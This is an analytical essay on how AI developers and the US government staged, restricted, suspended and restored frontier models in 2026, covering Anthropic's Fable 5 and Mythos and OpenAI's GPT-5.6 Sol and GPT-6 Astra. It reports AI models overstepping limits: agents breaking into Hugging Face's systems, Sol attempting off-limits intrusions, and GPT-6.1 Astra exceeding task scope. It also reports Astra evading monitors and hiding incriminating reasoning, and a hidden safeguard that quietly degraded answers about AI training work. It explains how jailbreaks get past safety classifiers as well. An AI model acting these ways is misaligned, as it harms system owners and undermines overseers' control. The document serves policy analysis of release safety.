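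The evidence is strongest for restricting what the feature would do. The share of images showing minimal attire fell by at least four-fifths within about two weeks, and a paywall alone wouldn't obviously change what subscribers asked for. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) note that OpenAI released DALL·E 2 in 2022 with filters on both requests and results, and they know of no evidence that anyone used it on a large scale to make sexual images of particular people. Stable Diffusion, whose users could switch off its filter, became a common tool for making such images. OpenAI also kept DALL·E 2 on its own servers and made users register, so the difference can't be attributed to the filters alone.

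Some abusers would have gone elsewhere. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, found that sharing and requests rose on three forums after the United States criminalised sexual deepfakes and the largest site for them closed. But people who seek out such a forum are more committed than someone who sees a reply on X and tries the same thing a minute later, and a refusal is most likely to stop the less committed user.

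## Claude Mythos and Fable 5: restriction, release, suspension and return

X opened Grok's image editing to everyone and restricted it only after the abuse had begun. Anthropic instead began by restricting access to Claude Mythos, a line of models unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. From April 2026 it gave the first model, Mythos Preview, only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use the models to defend computer systems. The partners include Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

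According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of one model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was open to the public, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer, went to a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Anthropic suspended both versions for everyone after an order from the US government.

| Date (2026) | Fable 5 | Mythos |
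|---|---|---|
| April | – | Mythos Preview opens to Glasswing partners only |
| 9 June | Opens to the public | Mythos 5 opens to a small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Anthropic suspends all access | Anthropic suspends all access |
| 26 June | Still suspended | The government approves Mythos 5's return to a set of US organisations |
| 30 June | The government lifts its export controls | The government lifts its export controls |
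| 1 July | Returns worldwide on Anthropic's own services, with other companies' cloud platforms to follow | Anthropic is still working with the government to readmit other partners |

Anthropic could learn from its Glasswing partners how capable such models were, but much less about whether safeguards meant for the public would hold, because organisations already approved for security work had little reason to attack those safeguards. To test them, it relied on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model on the developer's behalf. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) mentions thousands of hours of pre-launch red-teaming by the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams. None of them found a universal jailbreak.

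Anthropic then released Fable 5 to the general public in a single step. By 12 June it described the model as "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". If a few thousand outside security researchers had used Fable 5 first, Anthropic might have received a report like Amazon's when a halt would have affected few customers.

### The safety margin

Fable 5's defences against cyber misuse include safety classifiers. After the model returned in July, Anthropic published a list of what these classifiers should and shouldn't block. The list sorts uses into four categories. Two of them are "dual use", meaning the same work can help attackers or defenders.

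| Category | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block it |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses | Block it until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to trustworthy people |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as a precaution |
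| Benign use | Debugging | Allow it, though some mistaken blocks will occur |

Anthropic's condition for allowing high-risk work resembles an expansion criterion, but the company doesn't say which controls would be good enough or when it expects to have them.

The classifiers also have to distinguish high-risk searches for vulnerabilities from low-risk ones. Anthropic treats a search as high-risk if it would uncover flaws that other widely available models can't find. A classifier can't easily apply this test, because it screens a request before anyone knows which flaws the code contains. It probably has to rely on signs such as the kind of software or the detail of the request, and will sometimes be wrong.

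To allow for such mistakes, Anthropic set the classifiers to block some requests that it knew were probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and says it made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch.

A wider margin protects against stronger jailbreaks. Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 100 for risk, and requests become harmful at 70. If the provider blocks everything from 60 upward, the margin is 10 points wide. A jailbreak that lowers each score by 20 points then lets through some harmful requests, those with true scores from 70 to 79. If the provider blocks from 40 upward, the margin is 30 points wide, and the same jailbreak lets through only requests with true scores below 60. The user gets past the classifier but obtains nothing harmful. A jailbreak that lowered scores by 40 points would still get some harmful requests through.

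Anthropic calls a jailbreak minor if it unblocks only requests inside the margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific dangerous behaviour, so it is more serious than a minor one but less serious than a universal one. The company said in its June posts that all the Fable 5 jailbreaks reported to it by then were minor or entirely harmless.

A wide margin often blocks harmless users. Suppose that 100 of a million daily requests are harmful. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 90 of those and blocks 0.1% of the harmless requests, about 1,000. With a wide margin, it catches 99 and blocks 2% of the harmless ones, about 20,000. The wide margin therefore stops nine more harmful requests but blocks about 19,000 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if each of the nine could help someone attack a power station, but not if they would produce a crude phishing email.

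Anthropic sends blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so that the user still gets an answer. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* judged the filters almost certainly stricter than those of any other leading model. It gave "What is protein?" as an example of a request that triggered them.

At launch, Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that gave users worse answers when they asked for help with training advanced language models. Researchers objected so strongly that Anthropic made it visible the next day and apologised, telling Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Hiding a safeguard gives attackers less information for getting around it, but it also prevents honest users from reporting mistakes, because they don't know that a classifier has intervened. In the first days of a release, those reports are one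 of the best ways for a provider to learn where its safeguards are too broad.

A provider can widen the permitted uses of a model after release without admitting new users. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes one such update, after which the biology classifier blocked many fewer harmless requests. Microsoft did much the same when it raised Bing Chat's turn limit.

### The Amazon report and the order of 12 June

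Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. After learning of their report, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access for every foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic, the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday, 12 June, cited national security authorities and gave no details of the concern. By then the government had offered only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

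CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the order didn't require a general shutdown. Anthropic says it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it could comply immediately only by suspending access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises AI companies to consider whether they need controls for this purpose. The problem extends beyond nationality, because a provider that wants to be able to limit an emergency suspension to certain users has to decide beforehand which groups it might need to separate and record who belongs to them.

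Anthropic's main argument against the suspension was that weaker models could do the same things. In Anthropic's tests, models including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the method had allowed only routine defensive work from within the safety margin. If that is right, taking Fable 5 away would have barely reduced what an attacker who knew the method could do.

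Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and its post gives no success rates. Success rates matter because two models that can both find a flaw may still differ greatly in usefulness. If Fable 5 found such flaws in half of its attempts and a weaker model in one attempt out of 20, an attacker would need about 200 attempts with Fable 5 to find 100 flaws, and about 2,000 with the weaker model. The post also does not specify whether the weaker models had to search all of the code, as an attacker would, or received some indication of where to look.

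There is a reasonable case for the government's caution. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 is the same model, and only its safeguards keep those abilities from the public. Once credible researchers had bypassed the safeguards, someone needed to find out quickly what else the method would let people do. Anthropic's comparison covers the vulnerabilities that Amazon happened to find, and another user might have found worse ones in the same way.

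Other claims were circulating at the time, including the alleged jailbreaks that ZeroFox described. Officials who heard several such claims in one week could not easily tell which were serious.

Anthropic also argued that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would in effect stop all new releases, because every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses. That would follow only if the government applied its standard to every model, and not just to those with Mythos-level abilities, which, by Anthropic's own account, no other company had released.

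The terms of the order are harder to defend than the decision to act. Nationality is a poor guide to intent, and under the order an American criminal could have kept using Fable 5. The order also covered Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had given to users it had already vetted. The Amazon method can't explain why those users had to lose access, though worry about the programme's foreign partners might. US organisations that were using Mythos 5 to find vulnerabilities in their own systems lost access to it for two weeks.

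Based on the evidence Anthropic has published, a halt of a few days to test the method would have been sensible, but 18 days looks long. The government may have had information that it left out of its letter. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent process for this set out in law.

During the suspension, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made a similar proposal. It called for a standing process run by the National Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's body for testing AI (CNAS, 2026). These agencies would reproduce each reported jailbreak and its variants, test it on other companies' models and assess its severity. If that process had existed in June, the government could have determined for itself whether weaker models could do the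 same, which was the main factual question.

### The new classifier and the return

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It says the answers in the remaining cases may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

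If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A 99% block rate therefore protects a model well against casual users, but stopping a persistent attacker also depends on noticing the failed attempts. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days, partly to investigate jailbreaks, and combines this with monitoring meant to detect and shut down successful attacks.

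The figure also applies only to the technique in Amazon's report. After OpenAI blocked the well-known jailbreaks of 2023, lightly rewording the most effective one restored much of its success. Anthropic doesn't say how many reworded versions its new classifier would catch.

Because the model was offline, the technique couldn't spread among Fable 5's users while Anthropic worked on the fix. Anyone who had saved a copy of the technique would face the new classifier on 1 July. Patching the model before reopening it is the safest order, but few providers would take a model offline over a minor jailbreak, because every honest customer loses access too.

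The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic doesn't say how many more, but even a low rate could be noticeable. If a programmer's AI assistant sends 200 harmless requests in an afternoon and each has a 1% chance of being blocked, there is an 87% chance of at least one interruption. And if Anthropic is right that the Amazon method exposed nothing dangerous, it has made Fable 5 less useful to programmers in order to block harmless behaviour.

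Anthropic opened a programme on HackerOne, a site through which companies receive reports of security flaws, so that researchers could submit cyber jailbreaks for Fable 5. It also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock. It would have been better to have the HackerOne programme ready on 9 June, when the public began testing the model.

Anthropic promised government partners expanded early access to future models that substantially advance capabilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. That adds a stage before public release, though the company set no result that would delay the release. By December its latest public model was Fable 5.2, which is included in a tracker of safety risks from the testing company Gray Swan (2026). The tracker gives outsiders a source besides Anthropic's own figures. However, the low rates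 that Gray Swan highlighted for Fable 5.2 are for reward hacking, in which a model exploits loopholes in its task, and are not evidence about its resistance to jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's severity scale

Part of the dispute in June was that companies and governments had no common way to rate how serious a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale it had been developing with its Glasswing partners. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes.

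| Axis | Lowest scores | Highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | The attacker gets nothing beyond what existing tools offer (0 points) | The output is at expert level or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused (4 points) |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability (0 points) | It works on many targets and kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack takes skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt works on the first or second try |
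| Discoverability | Finding the technique takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential (0 points) | The technique is already public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

The assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the scoring ends and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the assessor adds the points from the four axes, and the total sets the level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it.

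The assessor can raise the resulting level, for example if a fix will take a long time or if the jailbreak becomes worse in combination with others, but can never lower it. The draft doesn't make clear whether an assessor could raise a finding that scored zero for capability gain. That could matter for a jailbreak that is harmless alone but supplies the missing step in a larger attack.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives examples from both ends of the scale. A harmless demonstration of a common database attack, like those in tutorials, is rated CJS-0, while a publicly shared prompt that turns off the model's safety behaviour for many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4.

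Anthropic's draft also uses the example of Log4Shell, a vulnerability in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. Under the draft, a jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw at that time, when no other tool could find it, would count as a serious capability gain. The same discovery today would count as zero gain, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

A moving baseline makes sense for deciding how urgently to respond to a new jailbreak. But like OpenAI's argument for releasing the full GPT-2, it doesn't account for the way many small gains can add up to a large one.

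### Scoring the Amazon finding

On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding scores zero for capability gain because weaker models could do everything in the report. That makes it CJS-0 regardless of its scores on the other axes. The rating would change if the method could also get the model to find vulnerabilities that other models can't.

| Axis | On Anthropic's account | If the method reaches further |
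|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0, which ends the scoring | Above 0, and up to 4 if it greatly speeds up experts |
| Breadth | Not needed | Probably above 0, because the report covered several vulnerabilities |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not needed | Uncertain, since the model wrote a demonstration for only one flaw |
| Discoverability | Not needed | 0 while Amazon kept the method confidential, more once details became public |
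| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-1 or higher |

The rating therefore depends almost entirely on capability gain, which Anthropic and the government had reason to disagree about. If they had had the draft scale on 12 June, they could have stated their disagreement more precisely, but they might still have chosen different levels. The developer also has a financial interest in a low score, so an outside body such as CAISI should at least check the score for capability gain.

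Anthropic is well placed to measure it, because it has a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. It could take 100 difficult security tasks and count how many the best widely available model completes ($B$), how many Mythos 5 completes ($M$) and how many Fable 5 completes with the jailbreak ($J$). The share of Mythos 5's advantage that the jailbreak gives an attacker is then:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{J - B}{M - B}$$

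Suppose the available model completes 20 tasks and Mythos 5 completes 80. If the jailbroken Fable 5 completes 26, the jailbreak has recovered 10% of Mythos 5's advantage. If it completes 74, the jailbreak has recovered 90%, and the safeguards have seriously failed. The tasks have to include some that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic reran Amazon's findings on weaker models, which can show that those findings were ordinary but not how much more the method could have produced.

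### The Frontier Model Forum's framework

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 of its own Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reports that the framework gives each jailbreak four scores from zero to three, in two groups. Severity appears to cover capability gain and scope, and likelihood covers ease of deployment and ease of discovery. The scores add up to a final rating from low to critical.

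A capability gain of three means the jailbroken model performs about as well in cyberattacks as one without safeguards. For scope, a jailbreak gets zero if it works for only one action or target, and three if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign. For ease of deployment, it gets zero if it needs constant expert guidance, and three if it lets a novice automate an attack with little effort. Ease of discovery ranges from techniques that require a lot of money, privileged access or special equipment to those that anyone can look up.

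The Forum treats capability gain as both a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. Simply adding the scores could rank jailbreaks in the wrong order, as two invented examples show. The first gives attackers little that is new but is broad, easy and public, so it scores 1, 3, 3 and 3, a total of 10. The second gives them the model's full abilities but is narrow, difficult and obscure, so it scores 3, 1, 1 and 1, a total of 6. A team that fixed jailbreaks in order of their totals would leave the second until later, although it exposes what the safeguards exist to protect. A ceiling based on capability gain would limit the first jailbreak's score. Anthropic's draft applies such a ceiling only when the gain is exactly zero.

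On Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would also score zero for capability gain under the Forum's framework. The Forum stresses that such a jailbreak may still be harmful and that companies should handle it through their usual policies and security ratings. It is taking comments on version 1.0 of the framework until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

Discoverability and ease of use are the axes that most directly affect how a jailbreak spreads. If a technique is easy to find, people can find it themselves, so its spread depends less on each user telling others. If it is easy to use, more of the people who hear of it can use it. Breadth may matter too, since a jailbreak that works for many purposes will interest more people. Capability gain measures how much damage each user could do, which the reproduction number does not include.

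These scores can become outdated quickly. Under Anthropic's draft, a powerful jailbreak that one researcher keeps secret gets zero for discoverability, but it would get the maximum score an hour after someone posted it on a popular forum. A provider should therefore also score an unpatched jailbreak as if it were already public, and use that score to decide how fast to work on the fix. Neither scheme has an axis for the number of people already using a technique, which the provider could estimate from its logs.

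Neither scheme sets a level at which a company should suspend a model. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms their severity. Kumari, in *Explained*, says the Forum's ratings are meant to rank risks so that companies can decide what to fix first. A provider could turn either scheme into a rule for rollback by adding a response to each level. For example, it might stop admitting new users at "high" and suspend the model at "critical" if it couldn't block the technique within a day. Governments and customers would then know before a launch what would trigger a suspension.

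### Easier targets elsewhere

Suspending or restricting one model achieves less if attackers can easily use another. In July 2026, the non-profit FAR.AI tested four models with 1,000 random combinations of known jailbreak techniques and 500 chosen by experts. FAR.AI counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biological or cyber threats. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) reports very large differences between the models.

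| Model | Universal jailbreaks found | Approximate cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 448 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 249 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | Over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | Over $14,200 |

None of the 1,000 random combinations succeeded against Fable 5, so the true success rate is probably below 0.3%, compared with about 6% for Grok 4.5. This independent result supports Anthropic's claim that its safeguards are strong, but only against techniques that were already public. An attacker with a new method might do better.

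When all four models could answer a request, Fable 5's safeguards mainly lead the attacker to use Grok or Gemini instead. The restrictions on Fable 5 still protect targets when an attack needs abilities that only the strongest model has. Someone who needs Mythos-level help to break into a well-defended bank can't get it from a weaker model, however easy that model is to jailbreak. FAR.AI's accompanying post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), therefore goes too far for these abilities with its subtitle, "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model".

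That protection lasts only until a rival releases a model with similar abilities and weak safeguards. A jailbreak of Fable 5 would then score lower for capability gain under both severity schemes, because attackers could get the same help elsewhere, even though the public would be in more danger than before.

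## OpenAI's releases of 2026: from approved customers to the public

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary procedure for AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release. Ten days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Fable 5's foreign users. OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reached its first customers 24 days into the agencies' 60-day period.

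### The order of 2 June

The order concerns models with advanced cyber capabilities. Agencies must build a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", and can work with the government to choose those partners.

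The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which normally precedes the public release, though news reports often describe them as a review before public release. If the partners then had the model for two weeks, the government could have seen it more than six weeks before the public did. The draft order had allowed 90 days, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns that the original version would make American companies less competitive.

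The order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. It also doesn't set out what should happen if the government finds something alarming during the 30 days. The government would have to persuade the developer to wait or use other legal powers, as it did with Fable 5. Because the tests are classified, outsiders can't check whether a model belongs under the framework.

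### GPT-5.6 Sol and its first 20 customers

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a "small group of trusted partners". There were about 20 partners, and OpenAI didn't name any, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

Accounts differ on who chose the customers. ABC News reports that the Trump administration approved them. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told staff that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (McNeal, 2026, *Trump administration gets OpenAI to slow-track new model release over security concerns*). OpenAI was vaguer in public, saying that the partners' participation "has been shared with the government". Perhaps OpenAI proposed the names and the government could refuse them, but neither has published how the selection worked.

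OpenAI said it was limiting the release at the government's request. It also did so because it couldn't be sure what people might do with Sol in combination with other tools, although it considered the model better at finding and fixing software flaws than at carrying out attacks, and below the company's risk threshold.

OpenAI said that government control of access shouldn't become "the long-term default" because it kept the best tools from the people who needed them, including cyber defenders. It still accepted the limits as the best route to a wider release "in the coming weeks". Fable 5 had been offline for two weeks by then, so OpenAI had a strong incentive to agree to the request, even though it was formally voluntary.

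The public release came on 9 July, after 13 days. In June, OpenAI had promised more testing with its partners, and Altman had reportedly told staff that a public release would follow if the preview went well. Neither specified a result that would delay the release. There seems to be no public record of what the partners found or why the government was satisfied. The preview may have had a demanding but undisclosed criterion for expanding access, or OpenAI may simply have waited until the government stopped objecting.

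In the 13-day preview, 20 trusted customers could find faults that honest users run into during ordinary work. The preview could show little about jailbreaks, as with Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos to its Glasswing partners.

### GPT-6 Astra crosses the Critical threshold

OpenAI considered its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, more dangerous than Sol. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its published rules for severe risks, defines capability levels called High and Critical. OpenAI may not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently" minimise the risks. For a Critical model, the safeguards must also sufficiently minimise the risks during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model.

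A model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target when given only a general goal.

| Date (2026) | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on it that didn't meet stricter security controls |
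| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some training of its latest models, and kept its largest planned run on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical |
| 3 September | Began the release |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it had reached its first conclusion only the night before. It therefore acted on suspicion, several weeks before it settled the rating. OpenAI also paused training because, in July, its own agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of cyber skills. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI now requires stronger evidence throughout training that a model behaves as intended.

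OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives the evidence for the Critical rating. In expert-led tests, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a web file. It also found a way to give an ordinary user's account full control of a hardened operating system.

Axios' *“Welcome to the AGI era,” OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September, with paying ChatGPT users and developers to follow "in the coming days". Enterprise customers had to switch it on themselves, according to the Michael Dukakis Institute. A first stage of a few days is long enough to catch crashes and obvious mistakes, but jailbreaks often take weeks to spread.

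OpenAI relied much more on limiting what the public could do with Astra. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version refuses advanced security tasks, including writing proof-of-concept exploits, which are programs that show a flaw can be exploited. A small group of testers got fuller access first, and OpenAI planned to extend it to other defenders later. On 1 September, OpenAI had declined to give a release date even for the public version, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

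Like OpenAI with GPT-5.6 Sol, Google restricted access to Gemini 4 Argon when it announced the model on 30 September, then widened access later. This sequence alone doesn't show how careful either company was, because a company could widen access after good test results or simply on a scheduled date. A better comparison would look at who had early access, what they were allowed to try, and what would have made each company wait longer.

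### Misuse and faults of the model

OpenAI says its safeguards for Astra must deal with the danger that a user might misuse the model and the danger that the model might do something harmful that nobody asked for. Measures that help with one often do little about the other.

| | Misuse by a user | Unauthorised action by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Example | A criminal asks for a way into a bank's systems | An agent breaks into another company's server to finish a task |
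| Published result for Astra | Refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests | Never tried to break into off-limits systems in a set of simulated tests |
| Published result for GPT-5.6 Sol | Refused 59% | Tried to in 56% of tests |
| Does vetting users help? | Yes, if the checks keep out the right people | Very little, because an honest user's task can trigger it |

On the jailbreak tests, Astra complied with 8.5% of requests, compared with 41% for Sol. The model itself makes these refusals, and OpenAI adds safety classifiers that may catch some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers high-risk. This is a form of staging by behaviour, since a user can lose permission for some uses but still have access to the model.

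OpenAI tested for unauthorised actions without its production safeguards, using the hardest tasks from the evaluation during which its agents had attacked Hugging Face. A result of zero is encouraging, but if there were only 300 tests, Astra's true rate could still be as high as 1%.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports a larger comparison, using a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. However, OpenAI also found Astra's reasoning harder to monitor. Astra was less likely to write down incriminating thoughts, and it sometimes evaded the company's monitors when testers told it to. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitors missed, although OpenAI has mainly seen such evasion when testers asked for it.

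OpenAI published more evidence for this release than it did when it widened access to Sol, but neither its post of 1 September nor the safety overview gives a minimum acceptable refusal rate. Readers can see that Astra did better than Sol, but not how OpenAI decided that 91.5% was good enough. If a later model refused 88%, they wouldn't know whether OpenAI should hold it back.

### Daybreak and GPT-6 Cyber

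Daybreak is OpenAI's vetted-access programme for security work. The Vanguard USA (2026), drawing on reports by CyberScoop and TechCrunch, mentions a Blue tier for defenders and a Red tier that gives a smaller group advanced or unreleased models for offensive red-teaming of computer systems.

| Access | Who has it | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GPT-6 Astra | Paying ChatGPT users and developers | General work, with refusals of advanced cyber tasks |
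| Early testing | A small group | Astra's advanced cyber abilities from launch |
| Daybreak Blue | Vetted defenders | The same abilities for defensive work, after the first testers |
| Daybreak Red | A limited number of customers | Offensive red-teaming, with GPT-6 Cyber from November |

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Cyber in early November and offered it first to a limited number of Red customers. The company says the model beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse. These customers therefore received a more capable model, whereas Blue's members mainly get fewer refusals from a model the public also has.

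Before the release, OpenAI used GPT-6 Cyber to find at least 81 new flaws in the Firefox browser. The model also worked on 948 flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, but reports disagree about what that work involved. CyberScoop wrote that the model developed exploits for them, while TechCrunch described a $1.2 million scan that prepared patches for 948 "potential issues". That is about $1,270 per issue, which is cheap for a defender and would be equally cheap for an attacker with the same model.

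Vetting users doesn't help if someone steals a vetted user's account. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added requirements for identity and account security, and the model checks in with the company more often for requests involving high-risk behaviour. OpenAI had already used identity checks in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. According to the summary *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, OpenAI saw objective checks as a way to admit thousands of people without deciding arbitrarily who deserved access.

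Some security researchers object that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can take open-weight models and remove the guardrails. OpenAI had made a similar complaint in June, when the government restricted access.

The objection is convincing for tasks that open models already do well. If an open model can write a proof-of-concept exploit for a known flaw, OpenAI protects nobody by refusing a defender's request for one, because an attacker can get the exploit from the open model in minutes. The defender must then use the same model or write the exploit by hand. The objection is much less convincing for flaws that only Astra or GPT-6 Cyber can find. OpenAI could relax its limits task by task as open models catch up, though it would have to keep testing those models to know when.

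OpenAI has responded mainly by promising wider access and doing some of the defensive work itself. In September it admitted that Astra's safeguards would cause more friction than it ultimately wanted, and said it would adjust them and expand Daybreak Blue. It now uses what one of its researchers called a "significant amount" of its computing power to find and patch flaws in open-source software for free. It has also announced a $1 billion initiative to support Daybreak members who protect infrastructure such as power grids and water systems.

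The free patches help everyone who installs them, including people who would never pass OpenAI's checks, but they don't fix flaws in software that a hospital wrote itself. That hospital needs access to a capable model, or help from someone who has it. In response to this problem, the June order directs agencies to make such tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, available to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities.

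### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra and released GPT-6.2

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but in September it decided not to. According to a headline reproduced in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the model didn't stay within the scope of its tasks. An agent asked to repair one program, for example, might also change the settings of another.

Because this was a fault in the model, limiting its release to vetted users would have been a poor remedy. Trustworthy customers often give an agent access to valuable systems, where it can do more damage by exceeding its instructions. Holding the model back until OpenAI had corrected the behaviour was safer, though difficult for a company that had already planned a release.

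The decision also fell outside the best-defined part of OpenAI's rules, the Preparedness Framework's thresholds for what a model can do in fields such as cybersecurity and biology. Those thresholds don't measure whether a model follows its instructions. In August, OpenAI had acknowledged that it needed an approach that went beyond the current framework, and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests that it was already applying one. Although that standard has visibly stopped one release, it is still hard for outsiders to assess if they can't see how far the model fell short.

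In November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, says that both were available to paying ChatGPT subscribers and through the API, and that both are rated Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests.

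Because GPT-6 Astra was already public, GPT-6.2 Astra's cyber rating gave OpenAI less reason to start with a few customers again. This is much the same reasoning OpenAI used for the full GPT-2, with the same weakness. But the self-improvement rating was new, and experience with GPT-6 Astra couldn't show how people would use an ability that was weaker in that model.

A cheaper model also received a Critical rating. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists GPT-6.2 Astra's output at $40 per million tokens (the word fragments by which providers charge), 20% less than GPT-6 Astra's, which must therefore have cost $50. Output from GPT-6.2 Sol, which is also rated Critical, costs $10, so the lowest price of output from a Critical model fell by four-fifths within three months. A lower price attracts more users and lets each attacker afford more attempts, so the safeguards have to withstand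 more attacks even if the model's rating stays the same.

The results of the same tests on both models, along with a pass mark that OpenAI had set before it saw the second result, would be the most useful evidence of why GPT-6.2 Astra was acceptable when GPT-6.1 Astra wasn't. Without the pass mark, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved enough or the company became more willing to accept the fault.

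### Three stages and a safety review

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes an internal process in which a model must pass a safety review before it can advance to the next stage.

| Stage | Who uses the model | What OpenAI relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Researchers, in isolated environments | Mostly isolation and monitoring, because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour |
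| Internal deployment | Employees, for practical work | More on the model's own behaviour, along with system controls and monitoring |
| External deployment | People and organisations outside OpenAI | The same protections, adapted to wider access |

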